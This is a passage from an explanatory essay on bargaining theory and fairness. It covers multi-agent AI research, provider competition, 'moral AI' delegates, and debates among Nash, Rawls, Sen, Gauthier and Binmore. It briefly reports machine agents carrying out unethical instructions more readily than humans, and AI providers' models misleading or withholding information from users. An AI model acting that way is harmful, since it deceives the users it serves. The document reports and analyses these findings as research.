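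The researchers used two learning methods. In the first, each agent accounts for how its behaviour affects what the other learns. In the second, a form of tit-for-tat, an agent cooperates by a chosen standard of fairness and punishes departures from it. They then compared pairs that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately.

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In two bargaining games, separately trained agents did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a standard, and much worse if they did not.

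The second bargaining game takes place on a grid. The agents can collect some coins only by moving onto them together, and each can collect others alone. Always collecting the shared coins gives the highest total but benefits one agent more, so a standard that favours equality lets the other agent occasionally take a coin alone. The tit-for-tat agents sometimes punished behaviour that followed another impartial standard because they mistook it for cheating.

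Two utilitarian agents scored 0.82 and two equality-minded agents scored 0.95, on a scale where 0 is complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the standards. A mixed pair scored 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which standard. Presumably the mixed pair does well when the agent that benefits more from the shared coins is the one willing to give something up.

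When each agent insists on the standard that favours it, either would do at least as well by switching to the other's. Suppose the first agent plays by the utilitarian standard and the second by the egalitarian one. If the first agent switched to the egalitarian standard, the two would be in equilibrium and the first would get 2. By the definition of equilibrium, it cannot get more than 2 by keeping to the utilitarian standard while the second agent plays by the egalitarian one. By the same argument, the second agent cannot get more than the 1 it would get by switching to the utilitarian standard.

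The proposed remedy is to give each agent a list of acceptable standards. If the other agent seems to be following a different standard, the agent picks again at random from its list. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as defection. If both agents choose evenly between the same two standards, the chance that they still disagree halves with each draw and is below 0.1% after ten. In the repeated version of the game in the table, agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no standard in common. In the grid game, two flexible agents scored 0.91.

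However, a flexible agent will give way to a stubborn one. Suppose each principal, meaning the person or company an agent acts for, can choose between a flexible agent and one that insists on the principal's favourite agreement. If two flexible agents reach each agreement half the time, the principals face this game:

| | Second agent flexible | Second agent insists on S |
|---|---|---|
| First agent flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
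| First agent insists on B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. In its mixed equilibrium, each principal chooses a stubborn agent one time in three, so they deadlock one time in nine. Flexible agents make deadlock less likely, but the principals still have to settle who gives way.

Stastny and colleagues also assumed that the agents know each other's payoffs, which real negotiators have reasons to hide. They suggested that future agents could discuss which bargaining axioms to adopt. Language models can now have this discussion, but they could disagree about the axioms too, as Luke and Matthew might.

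### Equilibria defined by values

In those games, the standard of fairness selects among equilibria without changing the agents' payoffs. In *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (2020), Montes and Sierra instead base each agent's payoff on its value. They score each step of a game from −1 to 1 by how desirable the new state is under that value, then average the scores to get the agent's alignment. An alignment equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the agents' alignments are the payoffs.

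Montes and Sierra left open the question of when an alignment equilibrium exists. Nash's theorem guarantees one in any game with finitely many rounds, players and actions if the agents can randomise over complete strategies.

Their example is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 6 per round, mutual defection gives each 3, and a lone defector gets 9 while the other gets 0. An agent that values personal gain scores these rewards on an even scale from −1 for 0 to 1 for 9. An agent that values equality scores each state by

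1 − 2 × |x − y| / (x + y),

where x and y are the agents' total rewards so far. Equal totals score 1, and a state where one agent has everything scores −1.

In the first version, each agent cooperates with a fixed probability in every round. If at least one agent values gain, both always defect. When only one does, that agent does best by defecting whatever the other does, and the equality-minded agent defects too to keep their totals equal. The equality-minded agent then scores 1 and the gain-seeker scores −1/3. If both cooperated, the equality-minded agent would still score 1 and the gain-seeker would score 1/3, so the equilibrium is inefficient. Valuing equality does not prevent this, because low equal totals satisfy the equality-minded agent as much as high ones.

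If both agents value equality, it is an equilibrium for both to always cooperate or for both to always defect, and either keeps their totals equal. Montes and Sierra report that any pair of equal probabilities of cooperating is an equilibrium, which is not quite right. If one agent cooperates 90% of the time, the other scores about 0.78 by doing the same but about 0.83 by always cooperating, because their choices then differ less often.

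In the second version, one agent can respond to the previous round, while the other still cooperates with a fixed probability. If the responsive agent values equality, she can use tit-for-tat, copying the other agent's last move. A gain-seeking partner then does best by always cooperating, which earns him 6 per round, whereas constant defection would soon earn him only 3. If the responsive agent is the gain-seeker, both end up defecting. So the result depends on what the responsive agent values, at least among the few strategies that Montes and Sierra allowed.

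### Competition between model providers

The company that provides an AI system may also have different goals from the people who use it. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* whether competition can protect users even if no provider shares their values. In their model, each provider commits to a way of conversing with users. Each user then picks a provider, talks to its model and acts on what she learns. Providers care about what users do, so they may have reason to mislead them or withhold information.

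To see how competition can help, suppose two drug companies, one selling drug A and the other drug B, each offer a medical chatbot. A patient is equally likely to need either drug, and both companies know which one she needs. She gets 1 from the right drug and 0 from the wrong one. Each company gets 2 if she takes its drug and it is right for her, 1 if she takes its drug and it is wrong for her, and 0 if she takes the competitor's. Each company therefore always wants her to take its own drug.

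But these biases are opposite, and the companies' payoffs always add up to 1 plus the patient's payoff. If she sometimes took the wrong drug, the companies would average less than 2 between them, so at least one would average less than 1. That company could switch to an honest chatbot. The patient would choose it, and the company would get 2 half the time, for an average of 1. So in every equilibrium she learns which drug she needs.

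Collina and colleagues call the general condition Weak Market Alignment. Let Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y) measure how much provider j likes user i's action aᵢ when the state of the world is y. The condition requires that, up to a constant and a small error,

- provider j's utility is the sum over users of λⱼᵢ × Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y), and
- user i's utility is the sum over providers of wⱼᵢ × Fⱼᵢ(aᵢ, y).

No weight may be negative, and λⱼᵢ must be positive whenever wⱼᵢ is. In other words, each provider's interests divide into separate parts, one for each user, and some mixture of the providers' interests in a user matches what she wants. For the patient, every weight is 1 and the constant is −1.

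If this holds and providers can offer each user a different model, then every equilibrium gives each user nearly as much benefit as a perfectly aligned provider could if it used only the information that all the providers share. If the condition holds for only some of the providers, the guarantee still applies, but the comparison is with a perfectly aligned provider that uses only the information those providers share. The guarantee is weak if they share almost no useful information.

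Competition between AI providers can fail to help users if each provider must offer everyone the same model. Suppose two users each want to find the right one of 20 options. Each user gets 1 for choosing the right option, 0 for choosing a wrong one and 0.1 for not choosing. A random guess is worth 0.05 on average, so an uninformed user does not choose. Provider 1 gets 1/3 if user 1 chooses correctly, plus 2/3 if user 2 does not choose. Provider 2 has the same preferences with the users swapped. If both providers reveal nothing, they get 2/3 each. A provider that revealed the answer would have to reveal it to both users, and its payoff would drop to 1/3. Revealing nothing is therefore an equilibrium, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

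With personalised models, provider 1 can inform user 1 alone, which raises its own payoff by 1/3 and lowers provider 2's by 2/3. The providers now face the two soldiers' Prisoner's Dilemma, with every payoff divided by three. Each informs its preferred user, which here benefits the users and leaves both providers with 1/3.

A stronger condition can protect users of anonymous models. Each provider's utility must be a weighted sum of the users' utilities, with no negative weights, and each user must have positive weight in at least one provider's utility. This is enough if the providers can reveal everything they know. But it requires providers to want users to do well, and a single new user can undo the protection, because a provider with a strong enough reason to keep the newcomer ignorant may withhold information from everyone. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantee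 when a new user arrives.

Collina and colleagues checked how well the two conditions fit survey data, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model, and adding more models improved the fit. Errors were about 30–40% larger for the stronger condition than for the weaker one. But the models were not competing, and the researchers measured average errors, while the theorems depend on the largest errors.

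The result also covers only cases where each user's payoff depends on her own action, as the patient's does. Personalised models might serve both officials perfectly by helping each argue for the rule they prefer, without resolving the conflict between them.

### Models that choose whom to represent

AI agents may also compete for an audience by choosing whose opinions to express. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Active Alignment*, model a population of language models that run social media accounts. Each agent divides its attention among several human groups by giving each group i a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. Its utility is

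β_A × Σ aᵢwᵢ − β_I × Σ dᵢⱼ(wᵢ + wⱼ)² − β_D × overlap,

where aᵢ is group i's share of the population, dᵢⱼ measures how much groups i and j differ, and the second sum runs over pairs of groups. The overlap measures how similar the agent's weights are to those of the other agents. The platform influences the three β values through its rules for ranking and promoting posts.

With two groups, the middle term is the same for every choice of weights and can be ignored. Suppose the groups make up 70% and 30% of the population. In an equilibrium where every agent gives some weight to both groups, the gap between the two weights must be

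0.4 × β_A / ((M − 1) × β_D),

where M is the number of agents. With two agents and β_A = β_D, the gap is 0.4, so each agent gives the majority 70% and the minority 30%. If β_A triples, the gap would have to be 1.2, which is impossible. Tripling β_D as well makes this kind of equilibrium possible again.

Wang and colleagues calculated the equilibria for a wide range of β values, using real data on people's politics, cultures and personality traits. They counted a group as excluded if its weight fell below 5%. On the personality data, exclusion occurred in 0.5% of settings for Qwen3-4B and 4.5% for its reasoning version. The rate was 0.2% for two 7-billion-parameter models without reasoning and 3.7% for a reasoning model of similar size. In one example, a higher β_D removed most of the exclusion.

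To get these figures, the researchers trained versions of each model on data from different groups, measured how much those versions differed, and put the differences into the formula. No model played the game, so the figures do not show that reasoning models choose to ignore people. The formula also penalises an agent that speaks consistently for one unusual group, because dᵢⱼ(wᵢ + wⱼ)² is positive even when wⱼ is zero. The finding that distinctive groups tend to disappear therefore follows partly from the formula itself.

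Wang and colleagues focus on equilibria where every agent gives some weight to every group, because they want to know when platforms can avoid exclusion. But a population of agents can represent every group even if no single agent does. In the two-group example with β_A = β_D = 1, there is also an equilibrium where one agent gives weight only to the majority and the other only to the minority. Without the constant middle term, their payoffs are 0.7 and 0.3, compared with 0 for both agents in the equilibrium with 70–30 weights.

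### Delegates that cannot defect

A person who delegates a decision can choose how far morality should limit the delegate. AI agents may not show moral restraint unless somebody builds it in. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) cites experiments by Köbis and colleagues (2025) in which machine agents were much more willing than human delegates to carry out fully unethical instructions. People also asked for more dishonesty when they could give the machine a general goal or training examples than when they had to dictate each action.

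Ao and Wu model a choice between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained AI, which can also defect. In their numerical example, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Some players are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation and so value it at 6. Players can't see each other's type, but they see each other's choice of AI before they act.

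Without moral AI, a conditional cooperator who expects others of her type to cooperate gets 6x from cooperating and 5x + (1 − x) from defecting, where x is the share of conditional cooperators. She cooperates only if x is at least 1/2, and below that everyone defects.

A visible commitment lowers this threshold. If a conditional cooperator uses moral AI, others of her type will see that cooperating with her is safe. She then gets 6 instead of 1 when she meets one who uses unconstrained AI and would otherwise have defected, but 0 instead of 1 when she meets a selfish person. If x is the share of conditional cooperators and nobody else has adopted moral AI, she gains from using it when 5x is greater than 1 − x, or x is above 1/6.

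Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, 70% of these cooperators use moral AI. The others prefer to stay free to choose, since they can cooperate safely with its users. On average, conditional cooperators earn 1.31, not counting their extra satisfaction, and selfish people earn 2.12 because they can exploit anyone who uses moral AI. Both types earn more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, but selfish people gain much more.

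Ao and Wu assume that a type becomes more common when it earns more. Moral AI at first brings out conditional cooperators' willingness to cooperate, but they earn less than the other type, so their share falls from 40% towards 1/6. Demand for moral AI falls to zero along the way, and everyone ends up defecting again. Without moral AI, both types would have earned the same, and the share would have stayed at 40%.

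Imperfections change where the decline in conditional cooperators stops. If people can see the other side's AI only 80% of the time, moral AI is less useful and its users disappear sooner, which leaves about 21% conditional cooperators. If everyone can see the other side's AI but moral AI's constraint fails 10% of the time, the share falls to about 15.5%, because being able to defect occasionally keeps moral AI attractive for longer.

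People may do better if they can refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI. There is then an equilibrium where everyone adopts moral AI, including selfish people, who would otherwise have nobody to deal with, and everyone earns 3. But other equilibria still favour selfish people, so a right to refuse does not guarantee this result.

The decline also depends on moral AI having to cooperate with everyone. Ao and Wu cite Tennenholtz (2004), who showed that programs that can inspect one another can sustain cooperation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. An AI that cooperated only with others committed to the same rule would work like Gauthier's constrained maximiser, so even a selfish person could benefit from using it. As with people, this requires a reliable way to check what another agent will do. Under the Agent2Agent Protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents,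 each agent publishes a card listing its identity and capabilities, but the card does not certify any limits on the agent's behaviour.

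## Whether bargaining power should count

Selfish people do well in Ao and Wu's model because they keep the option of exploiting others. Bargaining solutions can favour hard-hearted people even when nobody cheats. Suppose the openness official worries less about the records system failing, so that failure is worth 0.5 to him instead of 0, while the privacy official's payoffs stay the same. If p is the chance of rule A, the Nash product becomes (1 + p) × (1.5 − p), which is largest at p = 1/4. The chance of rule B, his favourite, rises from 50% to 75% only because he cares less about what happens if the two departments fail to agree.

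Some theorists accept that a settlement has to offer more to a party who now stands to lose less from a conflict, because he has less reason than before to give way. Critics answer that losing less is no moral reason for him to get more.

### Rawls's objection to Braithwaite

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, criticised Braithwaite's split of 26 evenings for Matthew to 17 for Luke because Matthew's threat advantage comes purely from how the two men feel about silence and din. If they swapped these preferences, the advantage would pass to Luke.

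Rawls then changed the instruments, making Matthew a jazz drummer who does not care whether Luke plays, and Luke a violinist who plays sonatas. On Braithwaite's analysis, it would be fair for Matthew to drum as often as he likes. Rawls objected that "to each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness". This result does not depend on Braithwaite's unusual way of measuring gains. If Matthew gets 1 whenever he drums and 0 whenever he doesn't, he already gets the most he can when the two fail to agree. He would refuse any agreement to drum less, so every bargaining solution that leaves both men at least as well off as disagreement has him drumming every evening.

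Rawls did not object to the mathematics, or to game theory as an account of how rational and amoral egoists might behave. He thought Braithwaite's mistake was to start from one particular dispute and treat everyone's preferences and position as settled. In his view, fairness depends on principles that people could accept before they know the details of the case.

### The choice of baseline

Braithwaite supposed that both men would play if they failed to agree, but bargaining theory does not require this. Suppose neither may play without the other's consent, so that both stay silent if they fail to agree. Silence is worth 1/6 to Luke and 0 to Matthew. If Luke plays on a fraction x of the evenings and Matthew plays on the rest, Luke gains (2 + 3x)/6 over silence and Matthew gains (9 − 7x)/9. The product of these gains is largest at x = 13/42, so Matthew's share of the evenings drops from 13/14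 to 29/42.

The table adds two other baselines. One is the mixed equilibrium of a single evening, in which Luke plays with probability 9/10 and Matthew with probability 5/8, giving Luke an average payoff of 3/8 and Matthew 1/5. The other is taking equal turns. Neither can improve on that unless the other loses, so bargaining leaves the equal turns unchanged.

| What happens without an agreement | Luke's share under Nash's solution | Matthew's share |
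|---|---|---|
| Both play | 1/14 (7%) | 13/14 (93%) |
| Neither plays | 13/42 (31%) | 29/42 (69%) |
| Each follows the mixed equilibrium | 109/280 (39%) | 171/280 (61%) |
| They take equal turns | 1/2 (50%) | 1/2 (50%) |

The preferences and the formula are the same in every row, so the results differ only because of the baseline, and the choice of baseline is a moral one. Starting from the din assumes that each man is free to play at home whatever it does to his neighbour, while starting from silence assumes that each is entitled to quiet. Both are familiar views about the rights of neighbours, and the game gives no reason to prefer either.

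With silence as the baseline, Luke still gets less than a third of the evenings, although silence is the worst outcome for Matthew and not for Luke. This is because Luke enjoys the trumpet. Just listening to Matthew gives Luke 40% of the most he could gain over silence, while just listening to Luke gives Matthew only 22%. Anyone who thinks Luke should not lose evenings for being tolerant therefore has reason to object to Nash's formula as well as the baseline.

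Braithwaite's baseline is also doubtful as a prediction. If Luke is already playing, Matthew gets 2/9 by listening and only 1/9 by joining in. Sen (1987) points out in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* that once talks have failed, someone who made a threat often has no obvious interest in carrying it out, and the other party may realise this. Threats are more credible if the parties will bargain again, because Matthew could then put up with a noisy evening to win concessions later.

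### Need and caution

Sen was writing about households, where partners both gain from cooperating but have conflicting interests in how they divide the work and the benefits. He thought bargaining power was important for predicting the result. A woman with little schooling and several young children may have much worse prospects than her husband if cooperation breaks down, and fear of this weakens her position. But Sen found it odd to call the resulting division just. He also observed that the winner of one round often gets the education or paid work that strengthens their position in the next. If so, counting bargaining power can mean justifying an unfair division by an advantage someone gained from an earlier one.

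Another of Sen's complaints was that Nash's solution uses too little information. It depends only on each person's payoffs from the possible agreements and from failing to agree, measured on scales that have not been compared with each other. Suppose a starving person and a well-fed person have to divide ten loaves, get nothing if they disagree, and each have payoffs proportional to the number of loaves they receive. Nash's solution gives them five each. Multiplying the starving person's payoffs by a thousand, to reflect how much more he needs the bread, does not change the division. This insensitivity to scale was the solution's main attraction for people who share no standard of value. But Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, cites an earlier result of Sen's (1970) that reasonable and definite social choices require some comparison between people, even when the strength of each person's own preferences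 is known.

The starving person would probably get less than half, because he can't risk getting nothing. Suppose Nina values a share of some good in proportion to its size, while Omar values it by its square root. Omar would accept a quarter of the good for certain instead of a 50% chance of getting all of it. The Nash solution maximizes (1 − s) × √s, where s is Omar's share, so he gets 1/3. If he were more cautious and valued a share by its fourth root, he would get only 1/5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does not remove this penalty for caution, since it gives him 38% with square-root payoffs.

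This makes sense as a prediction, since a cautious negotiator will concede more to avoid a small risk that talks collapse. It is harder to defend as a judgment about what Omar deserves, because in a conflict of values it penalises a person who would rather secure modest protection for privacy than gamble on getting all of it.

Concern for the other party can reduce a bargainer's share even more. Sen argued that a woman may get a worse deal if she has learned to attach less value to her own well-being than to her family's. Suppose a couple divide a good and both get nothing if they disagree. The husband cares only about his own share, while the wife values his share a quarter as much as her own. Nash's solution gives her a third of the good. If she values his share half as much as her own, it gives her nothing.

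One could reply that her payoffs already include her concern for him, so she gets a good result by her own standards. Sen answered that well-being is partly objective, since it includes health and nutrition, and that deep inequalities often last because the people who suffer from them come to accept them. But an arbitrator who overrides her stated preferences needs a theory of what is good for her, which bargaining theory was supposed to make unnecessary.

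Mariotti defends Nash's solution as the best an arbitrator can do without comparing people's gains. He thinks such comparisons are meaningful, but that arbitrators usually lack the information to make them. They can still try to avoid any outcome that would look clearly unfair if they had that information. An outcome fails his test if another available outcome would increase both the larger and the smaller of the two gains, even if the two people switch which gain they get.

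The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can fail this test. If the musicians' payoffs are comparable as they stand, it gives Luke a gain of 0.68 and Matthew a gain of 0.61. If Luke played on a quarter of the evenings instead, he would gain 0.63 and Matthew 0.69, so both the larger and the smaller gain would rise. Nash's solution never fails, because it maximizes the product of the two gains. Swapping the gains doesn't change their product, so any outcome that improved on the swapped pair would have a product above the maximum. Mariotti proves that no other scale-invariant solution always passes.

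This is a good argument for choosing Nash's solution over its rivals, but it does not answer Rawls's objection. Mariotti measures gains from the disagreement point and takes that point as given. His test is therefore impartial between Luke and Matthew only after Matthew has benefited from his threat.

### Mutual advantage and impartiality

The political philosopher Brian Barry saw two rival ideas of justice behind such disputes. One is justice as mutual advantage, where terms are just if they leave everybody better off than they would be without an agreement. The other is justice as impartiality, which expresses a concern for others that does not depend on needing anything from them. Barry defended the second idea, according to *Liberty, neutrality, equity* (1997), a Times Higher Education review of his *Justice as Impartiality*.

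Bargaining power has to count under mutual advantage, because a party who could do better by refusing has no reason to agree. The drawback is that someone with nothing to offer and no power to disrupt has no claim at all. Luke the violinist is in this position, since nothing he does matters to the drummer next door. Barry would consider Luke's claim to a quiet evening just as strong as if Luke could retaliate.

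Barry borrowed a test of what impartiality requires from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, under which principles are just if nobody could reasonably reject them as a basis for informed and unforced general agreement. Luke can surely object to a principle that gives the most evenings to whoever minds the din least. But Matthew can object to equal turns, because he would lose evenings that he could have won by bargaining. The test rules out Matthew's objection only if it is unreasonable to insist on what a threat could win. The word "unforced" suggests that it is, but this is a moral premise, and a defender of mutual advantage can ask what reason Matthew has to accept it.

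On the other hand, people do not usually think every use of bargaining power is unjust. Unions threaten to strike and employers threaten to hire someone else, and many people accept the resulting wages as fair, provided that neither side uses violence or fraud. This suggests a compromise in which some kinds of power count and others do not.

### Limits on threats

In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier accepted mutual advantage but restricted the baseline with a proviso adapted from John Locke. People may not improve their own position by making somebody else's worse, though they may do so to avoid worsening their own if there is no other way. Bargaining starts from what each party would have if everyone had kept to this rule. Matthew therefore could not gain extra evenings by threatening to drown out the piano.

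Gauthier tried to derive the proviso from rationality alone. In one of his stories, masters offer to free their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides would be better off without the coercion. But once the masters have given up the means to coerce them, the former slaves have no reason to keep serving. Gauthier concluded that rational people will not stick to a bargain that made sense only because of earlier coercion.

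This works if the masters cannot use force again. If they can, the former slaves may have a good prudential reason to keep the bargain, and the case against it must rest on the wrongness of slavery itself. The proviso then introduces the moral premise that Gauthier hoped to do without.

Gauthier's proviso is also hard to apply to the musicians. He judged whether one person makes another worse off by asking how the other would have done in that person's absence. Luke and Matthew would each play alone every evening and get 1 if the other were absent, but no rota gives them both 1. The proviso can rule out noise made only as a threat, but it does not determine who should put up with the ordinary disadvantages of having a neighbour.

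Another way to restrain bargaining power is to guarantee everyone a minimum, as Moehler does in his refinement of Nash's solution, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose Luke is guaranteed at least a quarter of the evenings. If the baseline is both men playing, the Nash product falls steadily as Luke's share rises above 1/14, so maximizing it under the guarantee gives him exactly a quarter. His share then depends entirely on the minimum, which Nash's axioms do not set. Someone could defend that minimum by appealing to Luke's needs or to the danger that people with too little will stop cooperating.

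### Agreements that ignore power

Binmore replies to the critics that an agreement that ignores power will not hold. Mariotti quotes him as saying that people who read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration have misunderstood Nash's purpose.

The musicians' case supports his claim about power less than one might expect. Each man does better by listening than by playing over the other, so every rota is an equilibrium, including one of equal turns. Stability in this sense does not favour giving one man 13 evenings out of 14.

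Matthew might still try to force a better rota by playing on Luke's evenings. He would lose 1/9 and Luke would lose 1 on each noisy evening, while Matthew would gain 7/9 from each evening that Luke gave up. He would break even if seven noisy evenings won him one extra evening, and gain overall if Luke gave in sooner. Whether this worked would be an empirical matter, depending on how stubborn Luke is, what the other neighbours think, and whether Matthew himself believes that equal turns are fair. Since people's ideas of fairness affect the outcome, a fair agreement may be more stable than the balance of threats suggests.

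Where stronger parties keep reopening agreements, Luke may be better off with a small share that lasts than with a larger one that collapses in a week. It would then be prudent for him to accept the smaller share. Showing that he had no grounds for complaint would require a further premise, that nobody can complain about the best arrangement their opponents will tolerate. The slaves in Gauthier's story could reject that premise, and Binmore does not need it because he claims no moral authority for his theory.

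### Choosing without knowing one's position

In his 1958 paper, Rawls proposed to remove the influence of threats by having people who already live under shared institutions agree on principles for judging complaints before they hear any. Each knows that the same principles will apply to everyone else's complaints and will bind them all in future circumstances that nobody can foresee. Rawls compared this to designing a practice in which one's enemy will assign one's place. Matthew would be unwise to propose that threats count, because he might be the more vulnerable party in the next dispute.

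However, these people still know who they are, and Rawls assumed that they are roughly equal in power. Someone who expected to be the stronger party in every future dispute could happily propose that power should count. Rawls's later original position prevents this by hiding each party's place in society.

Hiding people's positions can still lead to unequal turns. Harsanyi's version gives the chooser an equal chance of being each person, so a rational chooser maximises the average payoff. If the musicians' payoffs are comparable as they stand, the average is 0.75 when Matthew plays every evening and 0.61 when Luke does. Luke would therefore never play, which is even worse for him than Nash's solution. If Luke's payoffs had to be doubled to make them comparable with Matthew's, only Luke would play. On the original scales, a chooser who wanted the worse-off musician to do as well as possible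 would give Luke 9/23 of the evenings, or 39%.

Impartial choice therefore removes the disagreement point but requires the comparisons between people that Nash's solution avoids. It also requires a view about how much risk the chooser should take, and a reason for Matthew to choose as if he might have been Luke. Rawls and Harsanyi's reason is that morality requires impartiality, which will not persuade someone who accepts only mutual advantage.

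Evidence could settle part of the disagreement. Researchers could test Binmore's claim by checking whether agreements that depart from the balance of power break down sooner than others. They could also find out how often a weak position comes from earlier unfair treatment, as Sen suspected. But judging whether Luke has been treated fairly also requires justifying the baseline. The two officials might do this by agreeing that each rule will apply in alternate years if talks fail, provided they agree before either knows who would suffer more from a breakdown. If they cannot agree on that, Nash's formula can still forecast a settlement, but the official who does badly has no reason yet to think it fair.

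## Whether a random choice is a fair answer

Several procedures described so far end in a random choice, including the officials' shared coin toss, mixed equilibria, random dictatorships and maximal lotteries. Whether this treats the loser fairly depends partly on why the parties randomise.

A fugitive choosing between bridges randomises so that his pursuer can't predict his choice. In one version of the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the first bridge is safe, falling rocks kill 10% of those who cross the second, and cobras kill 20% of those who cross the third. The fugitive would take the safe bridge if nobody were waiting for him, but his pursuer waits at one of the bridges and wants him dead by any means. In equilibrium, he takes the safe bridge 30% of the time, the one with rocks 33% and the one with cobras 37%. He uses the most dangerous bridge most often because the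 pursuer has less to gain by waiting there.

The officials have no reason to hide their choices. If the privacy official convinced her colleague that she would play A, he would play A too. In their mixed equilibrium, her probabilities serve only to keep him indifferent between the two rules, so that he is willing to randomise as well.

People also randomise to give each claim a fair chance, rather than to outguess an opponent. *Taming Chance* (Elster, 1987) mentions a divorcing couple who toss a coin for custody of their children, and a hospital that allocates kidneys by lottery.

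### What a mixed strategy means

People in the officials' position would probably never toss private coins. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) observe in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* that people who randomise on purpose usually want to influence someone. Tax authorities, for example, audit at random and want taxpayers to know their policy. They also care how often they audit, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium would do equally well with any other mix of the same actions.

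This indifference makes mixed equilibria look unstable, since a player loses nothing by abandoning the prescribed probabilities. In 1973 Harsanyi proposed a solution, now called purification. Suppose the privacy official's payoff from agreement on A varies daily between 2 and 2.1, with every value equally likely. Only she knows today's value. Her colleague's payoff from agreement on B varies in the same way. In one equilibrium, each insists on their favourite rule when today's payoff from it is above a cutoff and gives way otherwise.

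Let x be the chance that a value falls below the cutoff, so that her colleague plays A with probability x. At the cutoff, she expects x(2 + 0.1x) from A and 1 − x from B. These are equal when x is about 0.33, so the cutoff is 2.033 and she plays A on 67% of days. She has a definite reason for her choice every day, but her colleague can't see it, so she seems to him to be randomising. As the variation shrinks, the probability approaches 2/3, as in the original equilibrium. Harsanyi showed that most mixed equilibria can arise in this way. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* adds concealment to his account by supposing that each player privately estimates the chance that the opponent will discover their strategy.

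Osborne and Rubinstein also discuss a version where the private information is irrelevant to the payoffs, such as whether a player feels insistent or giving. They object that people usually have reasons for deliberate choices. Such behaviour would also be fragile, because if a manager's decisions depended on his breakfast, a change in the price of eggs could upset everyone's expectations. Another interpretation treats the probabilities as what others believe about a player. This avoids irrelevant causes but predicts little, because it allows any action that is a best response to those beliefs.

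In *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, Rubinstein (1991) concludes that an equilibrium strategy should include both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal. He regards game theory as a study of the concepts people use in social reasoning, not an attempt to predict behaviour. This makes it hard to defend a mixed equilibrium as fair. If the privacy official insists on A because she feels strongly today, nobody has deliberately given her colleague a chance of winning.

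### Higher stakes can mean lower odds

Even if the officials tossed private coins, the odds would not reflect their stakes. Raising the privacy official's payoff from agreement on A leaves her own chance of playing A at 2/3 and lowers her colleague's, as the earlier example with a payoff of 5 showed. If her payoff rises from 2 to 4, his chance drops from 1/3 to 1/5. The last row of the table covers much higher stakes.

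| Value of A to the privacy official | Both choose A | Both choose B | They clash | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/9 (22%) | 2/9 (22%) | 5/9 (56%) | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2/15 (13%) | 4/15 (27%) | 3/5 (60%) | 0.80 |
| 99 | 1/150 (1%) | 33/100 (33%) | 199/300 (66%) | 0.99 |

If agreement on A is worth v to her, then in the mixed equilibrium her colleague plays A with probability 1/(1 + v) and her expected payoff is v/(1 + v). However large v is, this is less than the 1 she would get if both chose B. If they instead flipped a shared fair coin to choose between A and B, her expected payoff would be 2.5 when v = 4.

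*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) found the same pattern in law enforcement. Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding if the police are absent, loses 4 if they catch him and gets 0 if he obeys the limit. For the police, catching a speeder is worth 3 more than ignoring him, and patrolling when nobody speeds loses them 1. In equilibrium, the driver speeds a quarter of the time and the police patrol a fifth of the time. If a higher fine raises his loss to 9, he still speeds a quarter of the time, but the police patrol only a tenth of the time. Speeding falls if the police gain more from catching speeders. If that gain doubles to 6, he speeds a seventh of the time. The harm to other road users affects how often he speeds only if it changes what the police gain.

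Tsebelis's result is about games with no equilibrium in which each player picks a single action. The officials' game has two such equilibria, so if both officials knew how much more A now mattered to her, they might settle on A, though the mixed equilibrium gives them no reason to.

### Diamond and Broome on fair chances

Icard's *Why Be Random?* describes a familiar view in decision theory that it is rational to randomise only between options that look equally attractive. A lottery's expected value is an average of the values of its prizes, so it can't be higher than the value of the best prize. If fairness sometimes makes a lottery better than any of its prizes, fairness must add something that the values of the prizes don't include.

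In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to Harsanyi's argument that society's preferences should meet the same conditions as a rational individual's, including independence. Suppose two people want an indivisible good that is worth the same to each. If it is equally good to give it to either of them, independence implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to the first person. Diamond thought the coin was better because the second person would also have a chance. Harsanyi answered that society must be at least as rational as its members.

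Nash's formula, like Diamond, ranks a coin toss above simply giving the good to the first person. If getting nothing is the disagreement point, the product of the two expected gains is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the toss and zero for giving the good outright. But once the first person has won the toss, the product for giving them the good is still zero, so someone who reapplied the formula would toss the coin again. To avoid this, Diamond's defenders have to say that the second person's earlier chance still counts.

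Theorists could instead include unfair treatment in the payoffs. If being passed over without a chance lowers the second person's payoff by 0.2, giving the good directly to the first produces a total of 0.8, compared with 1 for the coin toss. Preferring the coin toss then satisfies Harsanyi's conditions, but those conditions may rule nothing out if theorists can redescribe the outcomes whenever they want to avoid a violation.

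In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), the philosopher John Broome also argued that a utilitarian account of random selection is inadequate. *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (Sharadin 2016) explains Broome's alternative, that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, when two people have equal claims to one kidney, no allocation can be fair in this sense, so a lottery gives them equal chances as a substitute. If one claim is stronger, the lottery should be weighted in its favor.

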